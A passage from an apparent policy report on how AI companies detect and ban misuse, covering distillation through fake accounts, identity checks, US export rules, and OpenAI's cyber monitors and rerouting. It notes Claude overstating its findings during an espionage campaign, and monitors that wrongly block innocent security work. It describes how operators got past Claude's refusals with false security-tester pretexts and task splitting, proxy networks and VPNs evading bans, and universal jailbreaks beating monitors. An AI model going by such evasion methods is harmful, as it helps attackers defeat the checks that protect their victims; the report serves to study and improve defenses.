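In June, Anthropic told Congress that it believed Alibaba had created around 25,000 fake accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million interactions with Claude, The Next Web reported. That is more than the February total for the other three companies combined. If the accusation is right, Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies did not keep Alibaba out, and OpenAI's decision to serve the group openly did not prevent suspected distillation there either.

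Anthropic responded to the February campaigns with new classifiers and other tools for finding coordinated accounts. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for legitimate customers.

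By November, some evidence suggested that such defenses were working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and Z.AI did not immediately comment. The article also reported that Moonshot expected longer gaps between its major releases if it lost overseas computing power, but better account checks would not cause that loss.

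### Resellers and cloud platforms

The three companies that Anthropic accused in February bought access from proxy services, so they did not need to open all the accounts themselves. These services operate large networks of accounts and resell their use. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, the network replaced it with another.

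These resellers also have ordinary customers. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab studied the "transfer stations" that relay requests from China and found them advertising on the shopping site Taobao, on GitHub and on Telegram. Some sold access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. They kept prices low by collecting free credits through bulk-registered accounts, splitting one subscription among dozens of users, or buying logins obtained with stolen card data.

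An ID check on the account holder does not identify the other people using a shared account. If Anthropic bans the account, it may cut off dozens of people at once, including some who thought they had bought a legitimate subscription.

The same problem arises when access is sold legitimately through cloud platforms. A company can buy access to Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of Anthropic. The cloud company usually signs the contract and sends the bill, so it may be the only one with the customer's registration documents. The customer may in turn build an app for other businesses. The company that trained the model may then be three steps removed from the person who wrote a request.

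Anthropic found that the proxy networks had spread their accounts across its own API and other companies' clouds, so a network that lost its accounts on one platform could continue on another. Anthropic now shares technical warning signs with cloud providers, other AI companies and the authorities. Its contracts could also require cloud partners and resellers to screen their customers, but Anthropic would depend on them to do so honestly. Sharing more names and documents would make evasion harder, but it would also send customers' private data to more companies.

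### What US law requires in December 2026

The United States has no general law requiring companies that serve AI models to verify who their customers are or who owns them. OpenAI's organization check and Anthropic's ownership rule are company policies. Sanctions law does forbid American businesses, including model providers, from dealing with certain people and companies, and providers screen customers partly to comply. The government can also restrict access to particular models, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models.

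In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, proposed broader identity checks for customers of cloud companies. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud infrastructure providers to run a customer identification program, in which they collected identifying information from foreign customers and made sure that their foreign resellers did the same.

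*The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* explains that the proposal would have required providers to identify each customer's beneficial owners by the same test that banks use. A customer would have been exempt only if it and all its beneficial owners were American. In the Singapore example, the 36 percent stake would have been large enough to require disclosure.

Even this proposal might not have covered a company that only serves a finished model. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* quotes the proposal's definition of cloud infrastructure, which requires that customers be able to run software "that is not predefined". Customers who rent a server can do this, but those who send questions to Claude or ChatGPT normally use software the provider has chosen.

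The government does not appear to have finalized the proposal. The policy tracker AGORA lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy of the document collected in March 2025. One of the two executive orders behind the proposal, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, was no longer in force after January 2025. The other, from 2021, rests on a national emergency that the government has continued, according to a notice on GovInfo. Cloud companies can check foreign customers voluntarily, but this proposal does not require them to.

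#### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

A different rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, does require some companies to learn who their customers' customers are. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centers to rent advanced American chips they could not lawfully buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the main control requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center that gives companies from China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

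The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation the chips can do. That is about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 334 of its newer B200s. Linked data centers count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between them.

Exporters must obtain information about how the foreign data center checks its customers and their direct and indirect owners. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale. Exporters therefore have a reason to refuse data centers that keep poor records. The duty can also fall on an operator that already owns the chips, because it may need a license to give new customers access to them.

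The rule can affect model companies indirectly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that BIS includes data centers serving a customer that trains models for a restricted company or only provides models to one. If an American AI company rents enough chips in a foreign data center and uses them to serve Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, the data center's operator may have to ask the AI company about that subsidiary, although no law requires the AI company to run a general identity check. The law firm expects operators to struggle to measure how much computing power each customer receives, which would be especially difficult when many customers share the same model.

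The same sales could avoid the rule if the AI company ran its model in the United States. According to National Law Review, the rule's text does not cover chips in American data centers, because those chips were never exported. The rule also removed an earlier export control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November rule therefore did not make Anthropic's ownership policy a legal requirement for every model provider.

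Foreign data centers that already provide large amounts of computing power to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS claims that a 2023 rule already required licenses when a restricted company bought a data center's capacity or was its main remote user. Operators that thought their earlier contracts were legal may therefore face an investigation, although Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claim open to challenge.

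#### A proposed law on remote access

Since at least 2009, BIS has not treated cloud services as something it can control, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. The November rule instead regulates the chips that run those services. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority by letting it regulate remote access itself. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress on July 30.

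IAPS, a research institute, thinks the bill could also change how BIS treats remote access to AI models. BIS might then be able to require a license before a provider served a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore, even from computers in the United States. A provider that needed licenses for some customers would have to identify them, though the bill itself would not require providers to verify every customer.

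## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude and the limits of bans

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. It banned their accounts over the next ten days, but the hackers still got into a handful of their targets and copied data. Providers check identity and ownership to keep such users out. When those checks fail or do not apply, providers have to notice the misuse, find the accounts involved and close them.

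### What Anthropic found

The main source for the campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic did not name the targets.

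The hackers worked through Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run software on its own. People chose the targets, and Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of this tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and exploiting it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

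Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It overstated what it had found and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got its help partly by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defenses, a claim a real penetration tester would also make. They divided the work among many accounts, and the separate pieces often looked harmless.

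In December 2025, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). When Representative Seth Magaziner asked why it had taken so long, Graham said the operators had divided the work into separate tasks, given Claude a false story and used a private network to hide their location. Two weeks is fast compared with many espionage investigations, but slow when a model can find and exploit a flaw in an afternoon.

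### Doubts about the report

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check or use. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organizations can search for in their own systems. He added that the techniques were standard and that existing tools could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in.

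Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. He acknowledged that people had built the software that directed Claude, and called building it the hardest part of the operation. He estimated that the same attacks would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

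His reply answers Beaumont's first objection only for organizations that received the indicators. It leaves most of Easterly's questions open, because Anthropic has not released the prompts, code or failures that would show how much Claude contributed. The day after publishing its summary, Anthropic also corrected its description of Claude's peak activity from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

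The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a model whose American provider could watch the group's activity, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen.

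In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now used the same methods as the 2025 campaign. This makes it less likely that the campaign was a misunderstanding or a one-off, though the evidence again comes from Anthropic.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic runs classifiers that look for cyber misuse and also uses YARA rules, which security teams normally write to recognize malicious software by its patterns. In 2025, one of these systems raised an automated alarm, and people started investigating at once. They used Claude to go through the large amount of data the case produced.

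A person has to review a flagged request because software may detect that it is suspicious without identifying its purpose. In this campaign, the reviewers had to decide whether the requests were part of a security test or an attack.

Anthropic then had to find the group's other accounts, because closing only the one it first detected would have warned the hackers and left the rest running. Waiting to find every account before banning any would have given the hackers more time inside their victims' systems. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, which limited the harm but gave the group some warning.

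An earlier OpenAI case shows why a provider cannot rely on counting each account's violations. *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (The Hacker News, 2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation to make one small improvement to the malware, and then abandoned the account. A policy of banning accounts only after a third violation would never have stopped this person, so OpenAI had to recognize that the accounts belonged together.

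A provider can also warn a user or temporarily suspend the account. A warning makes sense for someone who has misunderstood a rule, but a spy who received one would know to change methods. Milder options include sending a flagged request to a less capable model. Banned users can usually appeal.

After a provider closes the accounts, it can warn the victims and improve its detection. Anthropic notified affected organizations and the authorities and gave technical details to other AI companies. It improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier.

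The table compares what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about each step. The OpenAI column draws mainly on *Our commitment to community safety*, which deals with violence, and the Anthropic column draws mainly on the company's help pages and its accounts of past cases.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Software scans for signs of misuse | Classifiers and pattern-matching rules scan for misuse |
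| Human review | Reviewers consider the context, then dismiss the flag, escalate it or act | Investigators take up serious cases |
| Linked accounts | May ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones | Bans related accounts as investigators find them |
| Warning or suspension | May suspend an account | Asks some flagged users for ID |
| Ban | Aims to act immediately once it finds a "bannable offense" | May ban a user for repeated violations |
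| Notice to others | Refers some cases to police | Notifies victims and authorities "as appropriate" |
| Changes to safeguards | Has promised better detection of banned users who return | Updates classifiers after major cases |

Neither company appears to publish how many violations lead to a ban or to promise a warning first. OpenAI has a zero-tolerance rule for using its tools to assist violence, so one offense can be enough for a ban. For other misuse, its terms let it suspend accounts and report violations to police at its own discretion, according to ConductAtlas. The companies have a reason to be vague, because an attacker who knew the limit could stay just below it. But honest users in fields such as security research also cannot tell how close they are to losing their accounts.

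A typical ban also receives much less attention than the published cases suggest. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and its staff summarized the activity on each one. But it banned millions of accounts in the first half of 2026, and it cannot have investigated more than a tiny fraction of them as thoroughly as it investigated the espionage campaign in September 2025.

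### OpenAI's 2026 bans and the harm that came first

OpenAI published at least five accounts of banned networks in 2026. In February, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described, among other cases, a Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered two groups of accounts that probably came from China. Later reports gave more detail about how OpenAI found the users and what those users had already done.

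OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on July 31, describes another Cambodian fraud ring, which OpenAI had shut down earlier in the year. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. Members used ChatGPT to invent romantic partners and investment experts, translate messages to victims, and make images of forged documents, including passports. OpenAI estimated from their conversations that they may have contacted hundreds of people. Some conversations mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses.

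OpenAI acted after the harm had started, and it needed another company's help to notice the operation. It is hard to tell from a request to translate a love letter whether the sender is running a scam. WhatsApp could see a different part of the operation because the scam ring also used its service to talk to victims. OpenAI passed technical signals to other companies and the authorities, so the bans may have helped stop fraud outside ChatGPT.

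The influence campaigns that OpenAI disclosed on October 8 had also been running for some time. The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to offer articles, mostly about the US-Iran war, to small and medium news outlets. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI found almost 100 published articles, the first from July 2025 and the last from October 2026. The campaign had been placing articles for about 15 months when OpenAI announced the bans.

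The Russian group ran a fake research center in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. OpenAI rated the campaign's impact as Category 5 on a six-point scale, the highest rating it had given to a campaign it disrupted, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. The rating reflected effects outside the internet. According to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators reported that they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during World War II. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's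 supporters from entering the country.

The operators had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and those reports helped OpenAI expose the operators. The reports were not fully reliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes operators asking ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for. OpenAI could not confirm all of their claims with outside evidence. It did not disclose how many accounts it had banned.

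In a third case, OpenAI seems to have stepped in before a campaign had much effect. In August, it announced that it had banned Russian accounts promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel, whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. The investigation started with AI-written social media posts and led to the rest of the operation, which had reached relatively small audiences. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that these users had got around OpenAI's restrictions with VPNs.

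Misuse is easier to detect early when the request itself is dangerous. A provider can block a request to break into a computer before the model answers, but much of the work behind a scam or propaganda campaign is ordinary writing and translation. The best evidence of harm may be on a messaging service or in a newspaper, where the provider will see it late or not at all.

A ban also does less damage to an operation that relies only partly on AI. The Russian group's employees in Latin America produced most of the research center's original content, and they could have continued without ChatGPT. Some groups come back after a ban. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes accounts linked to a Russian campaign that the company had exposed a year earlier. The group had returned to ChatGPT and was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos, which OpenAI could not stop.

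### Tumbler Ridge and the decision not to tell police

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. About 25 others were injured. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without telling police.

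OpenAI confirmed and explained the ban in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules and closed the account. The reviewers also considered whether to inform the police, but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral.

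So the reviewers judged her conversations serious enough to warrant a ban but not a call to the police. The ban ended her access to that account but did not put her in contact with anyone who could assess whether she was dangerous. It may also have removed OpenAI's best source of information about what she was thinking.

Van Rootselaar also had a second account, having somehow evaded the systems that are supposed to stop banned users from opening new ones. OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary said the company discovered it only after police had published Van Rootselaar's name, according to The Canadian Press (2026). OpenAI then gave the account to the police. The name was enough to find the account, which suggests that it contained some identifying detail that OpenAI's systems had failed to connect with the banned one.

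OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return. It also changed its threshold so that it would now refer a case like this one to police, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. In its current statement on community safety, OpenAI says it reviews whether flagged activity shows that a user "may carry out an act of violence". This wording does not require an imminent plan, though it leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment.

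OpenAI (2026) has a separate policy for requests from the authorities. Since January 1, 2026, it has promised to give governments user data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious physical injury. This policy would not have helped the police in June 2025, because they need to know that an account exists before they can ask about it.

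No one can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to find grounds to act, and the attack was still eight months away. A lower threshold means more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone, such as novelists or teenagers venting. Some people in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot for fear of a police visit. The case for the new threshold is that police can combine a report with what they already know about a person, while OpenAI's reviewers see only the conversations.

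### Would identity checks have stopped the 2025 campaign?

Anthropic began asking individual Claude users for ID in April 2026, seven months after it discovered the espionage campaign. Requiring ID from every user in 2025 would have made the group's network of accounts more expensive to set up. It might also have helped investigators link the accounts, which could have shortened the ten days they spent mapping the operation.

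The check would probably not have stopped the group altogether. Ordinary fraudsters already get around ID checks, and a state-sponsored group has more money and better access to documents. A check triggered only when an account looks suspicious would have come too late, because the main difficulty in 2025 was noticing that anything was wrong.

Attackers can also take over the account of a customer who has passed every check. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters, who broke into companies and stole API keys, the codes that let programs use a customer's account. They used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, and an identity check on that account would have led Anthropic to the victim of the theft.

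An ID check also would not have tested the operators' claim to be security testers. Asking for proof of the target's permission would have been more useful, since the group had none, although it could have forged a letter. Evidence of professional work, such as rewards for reporting security flaws, can also mislead. One attacker in the September report claimed to have collected such rewards, of $2,000 and $5,000, from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

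Nobody outside Anthropic can estimate how much difference ID checks would have made, because the company has not published how many accounts the group used, how it registered and paid for them, or whether any belonged to someone else. Knowing how many people ran the accounts and how quickly they replaced the ones Anthropic closed would also help.

If Anthropic still has the records, it could run its current triggers for ID checks on the activity from September 2025 and count how many of the group's accounts it would have asked for ID before the first successful break-in. If only a few, the checks would have added little to the bans.

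Anthropic could also compare how often verified and unverified accounts have later turned out to be misusing Claude since April 2026. A simple comparison would mislead, because many users asked for ID had already raised suspicion. The spot checks some users have reported would provide better evidence if Anthropic chooses those accounts at random.

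## GPT-5.3-Codex and the rerouting of flagged users

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code and the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Most users could start without showing ID. But if OpenAI's software detected suspicious security work on an account, it rerouted requests to GPT-5.2, an older and weaker model, and the user had to verify their identity to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex. Rerouting let OpenAI restrict accounts it was unsure about without banning them. A week after the release, a paying customer complained of being switched without notice.

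### What the High rating required

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules for the most serious risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High cyber capability as removing the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale. A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires safeguards to be in place before OpenAI releases a High model. The framework mentions a trusted access program as one possible safeguard, so OpenAI had some choice in how to meet the requirement.

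OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for High capability. In one of these tests, the Cyber Range, a model has to carry out complete attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the security lab Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks.

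### How the monitors worked

OpenAI sorted security requests into three categories. The model helps fully with low-risk dual-use work, which includes ordinary and educational tasks. For high-risk dual-use work, which includes complex exploitation and large-scale scanning, OpenAI trained the model to help as much as it could while leaving out the riskiest information. The model is supposed to refuse harmful actions, such as stealing credentials or data from someone else's system.

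Separate software monitored the conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picked out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower model then reasoned about which category it belonged to. OpenAI used the results to reroute some risky traffic, record strikes against accounts and find cases for human reviewers.

The monitor raised many false alarms in testing. OpenAI measured its recall, the share of risky messages it caught, and its precision, the share of flagged messages that really were risky. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second stage had these results:

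| What the monitor read | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four of the responses the monitor flagged were therefore false alarms. OpenAI had chosen to catch more of the dangerous activity, even if that sometimes meant blocking low-risk work. The examples included borderline cases and past jailbreaks, so these percentages do not measure how often the monitor was wrong in ordinary use.

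The monitor also missed some dangerous activity. OpenAI's red teams spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on every test request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it expected to catch and act against users who succeeded with a jailbreak. This argument is weaker for a jailbreak that evades the monitor, because the monitor's flags trigger the deeper account review. But an attacker would probably set off some flags while searching for such a jailbreak.

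### Checking a request or a whole account

Suppose a developer asks Codex, OpenAI's coding product, to test a login page for weaknesses on Monday and to change the color of a button on Tuesday. If Monday's request is flagged, request-level checks affect only that request, but account-level checks can count the flag against the developer. Tuesday's request may then also go to GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex.

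Account-level checks add up risk over time, so they can catch an attacker who splits a harmful job into parts, as the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign did. But they also affect work unrelated to security, and OpenAI called account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained".

OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety* that it planned to move to request-level checks "in most cases", and acknowledged that its verification program, Trusted Access for Cyber, might not suit everyone. A web developer who tests one login page a year has little reason to submit a passport. Under request-level checks, that developer would get a worse answer to one request at most.

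OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives the rules, as of November 25, 2026, for businesses that build apps on its models. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organization. If the business labels each end user's traffic with a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Customers who believe OpenAI has limited them by mistake can contact support to regain access before a seven-day period ends.

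OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from customers with zero data retention, probably because it cannot review their prompts later.

### What users experienced

At first, many users had no way of knowing that OpenAI had switched them to GPT-5.2. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, a Pro subscriber said that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering, and later wrote that the problem had returned even after verification.

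OpenAI's documentation confirms that the notices came late. When it was published, only an early test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed notices about rerouting, and the company promised to add them to all its Codex products within days. API customers could find the name of the responding model in their logs.

Some developers thought the flags were wrong. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user accused the company of removing access through "false triggers about cybersecurity". Others believed a bug had caused some early flags and that OpenAI had since fixed it. OpenAI gave users a command for reporting mistaken rerouting and said it was still adjusting its classifiers. Complaints continued with later models, and Vaughan (2026), who blogs about Codex, was still collecting them in July.

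OpenAI has not published how many accounts it rerouted or how many of those it flagged by mistake. It said only that it expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". That forecast is about traffic, not people, so it could be accurate even if thousands of people lost access to the model they had chosen.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent people when attackers are rare. In an illustrative example, with numbers that do not come from OpenAI, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90 of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others.

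| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent accounts | About 1,000 | About 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All accounts | About 1,090 | About 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flagged accounts that are malicious is

90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 0.083, or about 8 percent.

The detector wrongly flags only one innocent account in a thousand, but there are almost 10,000 innocent accounts for every malicious one. The share of flagged accounts that are malicious depends heavily on that ratio. If 1,000 of the accounts were malicious and the detector worked equally well, that share would be about 47 percent.

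If the provider in the first example banned every flagged account, it would stop 90 attackers and shut out about 1,000 innocent people. Rerouting the accounts to a weaker model would do less harm to the innocent users, but the attackers would still get some help. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 47 percent of the scenarios, compared with 80 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Asking for ID lets innocent users regain access. If 80 percent of the flagged innocent users verify themselves, and half of the attackers pass with forged or borrowed documents, the provider restores access to 800 innocent users and 45 attackers. The other 200 innocent users and 45 attackers fail or refuse the check. Only about 18 percent of that group is malicious, so a provider that treated a refusal to show ID as proof of guilt would usually be wrong.

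Human review can make bans much more accurate. If reviewers correctly confirmed 72 of the 90 attackers and wrongly confirmed 20 of the 1,000 innocent users, 78 percent of the resulting bans would be justified. Waiting for several automated flags before banning someone helps less than it seems to, because the mistakes are not independent. A penetration tester whose normal work resembles an attack will set off the same detector every day and soon have more flags than a cautious attacker.

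### Refusing, rerouting or suspending

A provider also has to consider what each response tells an attacker. The table includes silent rerouting because some GPT-5.3-Codex users experienced it.

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One answer; the user can rephrase the request or do other work | Which request crossed the line |
| Visible rerouting | A weaker answer, or weaker answers to everything if the whole account is affected | That the monitors noticed something, and which model is now answering |
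| Silent rerouting | A weaker answer and possibly hours spent looking for the cause | Little at first, though worse answers or logs may reveal the switch |
| Suspension | All access, including for unrelated work | That the provider has identified the account, but not necessarily how |

Refusals harm innocent users the least, but an attacker who gets an immediate refusal can keep rewording the request until something works. Counting strikes against an account limits this but brings back the problems of account-level checks.

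Visible rerouting suits doubtful cases, provided it covers only the suspicious request. Innocent users still get an answer and know why it may be worse. Attackers are also alerted and may move to another account, but they would often discover hidden rerouting anyway. The Hacker News user needed only the program's own logs to discover the silent switch, so a skilled attacker would probably have been fooled only briefly. Hiding the switch also kept honest users from correcting the error if they were flagged by mistake. Anthropic's hidden limits in Fable 5 later raised similar objections.

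Suspension makes sense when the provider has strong evidence or when one more answer could do serious damage. It ends the attacker's experiments on that account. But it would severely penalize the 1,000 innocent users in the example for a detector's mistake.

### What replaced the design

OpenAI first extended the High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model with GPT-5.4 Thinking, released on March 5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), these safeguards built on the approach for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI later removed GPT-5.3-Codex and its fallback, GPT-5.2, from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, as users discussed in *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*.

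OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July, with three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol was the most capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two-stage monitoring much like the earlier system. A fast classifier looks for conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a reasoning model then blocks responses that it places in a high-risk category. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it produces an answer. If these classifiers predict harmful content, the system pauses the answer while another check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

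OpenAI estimated that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledged that they could hinder innocent users. The monitoring system caught 80.6 percent of risky cyber examples in a difficult test. OpenAI had reported precision for GPT-5.3-Codex but did not report it with this figure, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the additional blocks were mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more.

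Flagged users now see a message that their request needs additional safety checks. The answer continues after a delay if it passes; otherwise, they see "This content can't be shown". OpenAI lets them retry with Luna but promises not to switch them without telling them. Vaughan said flagged GPT-5.6 Sol traffic still goes to GPT-5.2, which does not match OpenAI's help page.

OpenAI has only partly moved to request-level checks. After an account sends many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run the extra checks on everything the account sends to Sol or Terra, including questions unrelated to security. The developer who wants to change a button's color now usually gets a slower answer instead of one from a weaker model. Further risky activity can extend this period, and a complaint about one response does not end it.

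GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level, above High. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different response to accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. They keep the same model, but it refuses most of the dual-use security work it would normally do. A flagged web developer is better off than with a switch to GPT-5.2, because they can still use the stronger model for everything else, but a flagged penetration tester benefits little. Refusals look much the same under the normal and stricter rules, so users may not realize that OpenAI has restricted them.

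Astra also has a monitor that looks for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions. It can pause or end a task even when the user isn't suspected of misuse. In some products, the user can review what happened and resume the task, but a stopped API task cannot continue. OpenAI kept the GPT-5.6 safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two less capable models it released later that month.

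OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests after tests showed that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. He thinks the change only partly solved the problem.

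## OpenAI's access levels for security work

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and began rerouting flagged users to a weaker model. The same day, it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a program through which security professionals could avoid this restriction by verifying their identity. OpenAI's classifiers would then block less of their work. The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's line of security products, and has two levels. Individuals and organizations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which loosens the safeguards on some general-purpose models. Only organizations can apply for Daybreak Red, which also loosens the safeguards on newer models and gives access to the Cyber models, which OpenAI trains to find and exploit software flaws.

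### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

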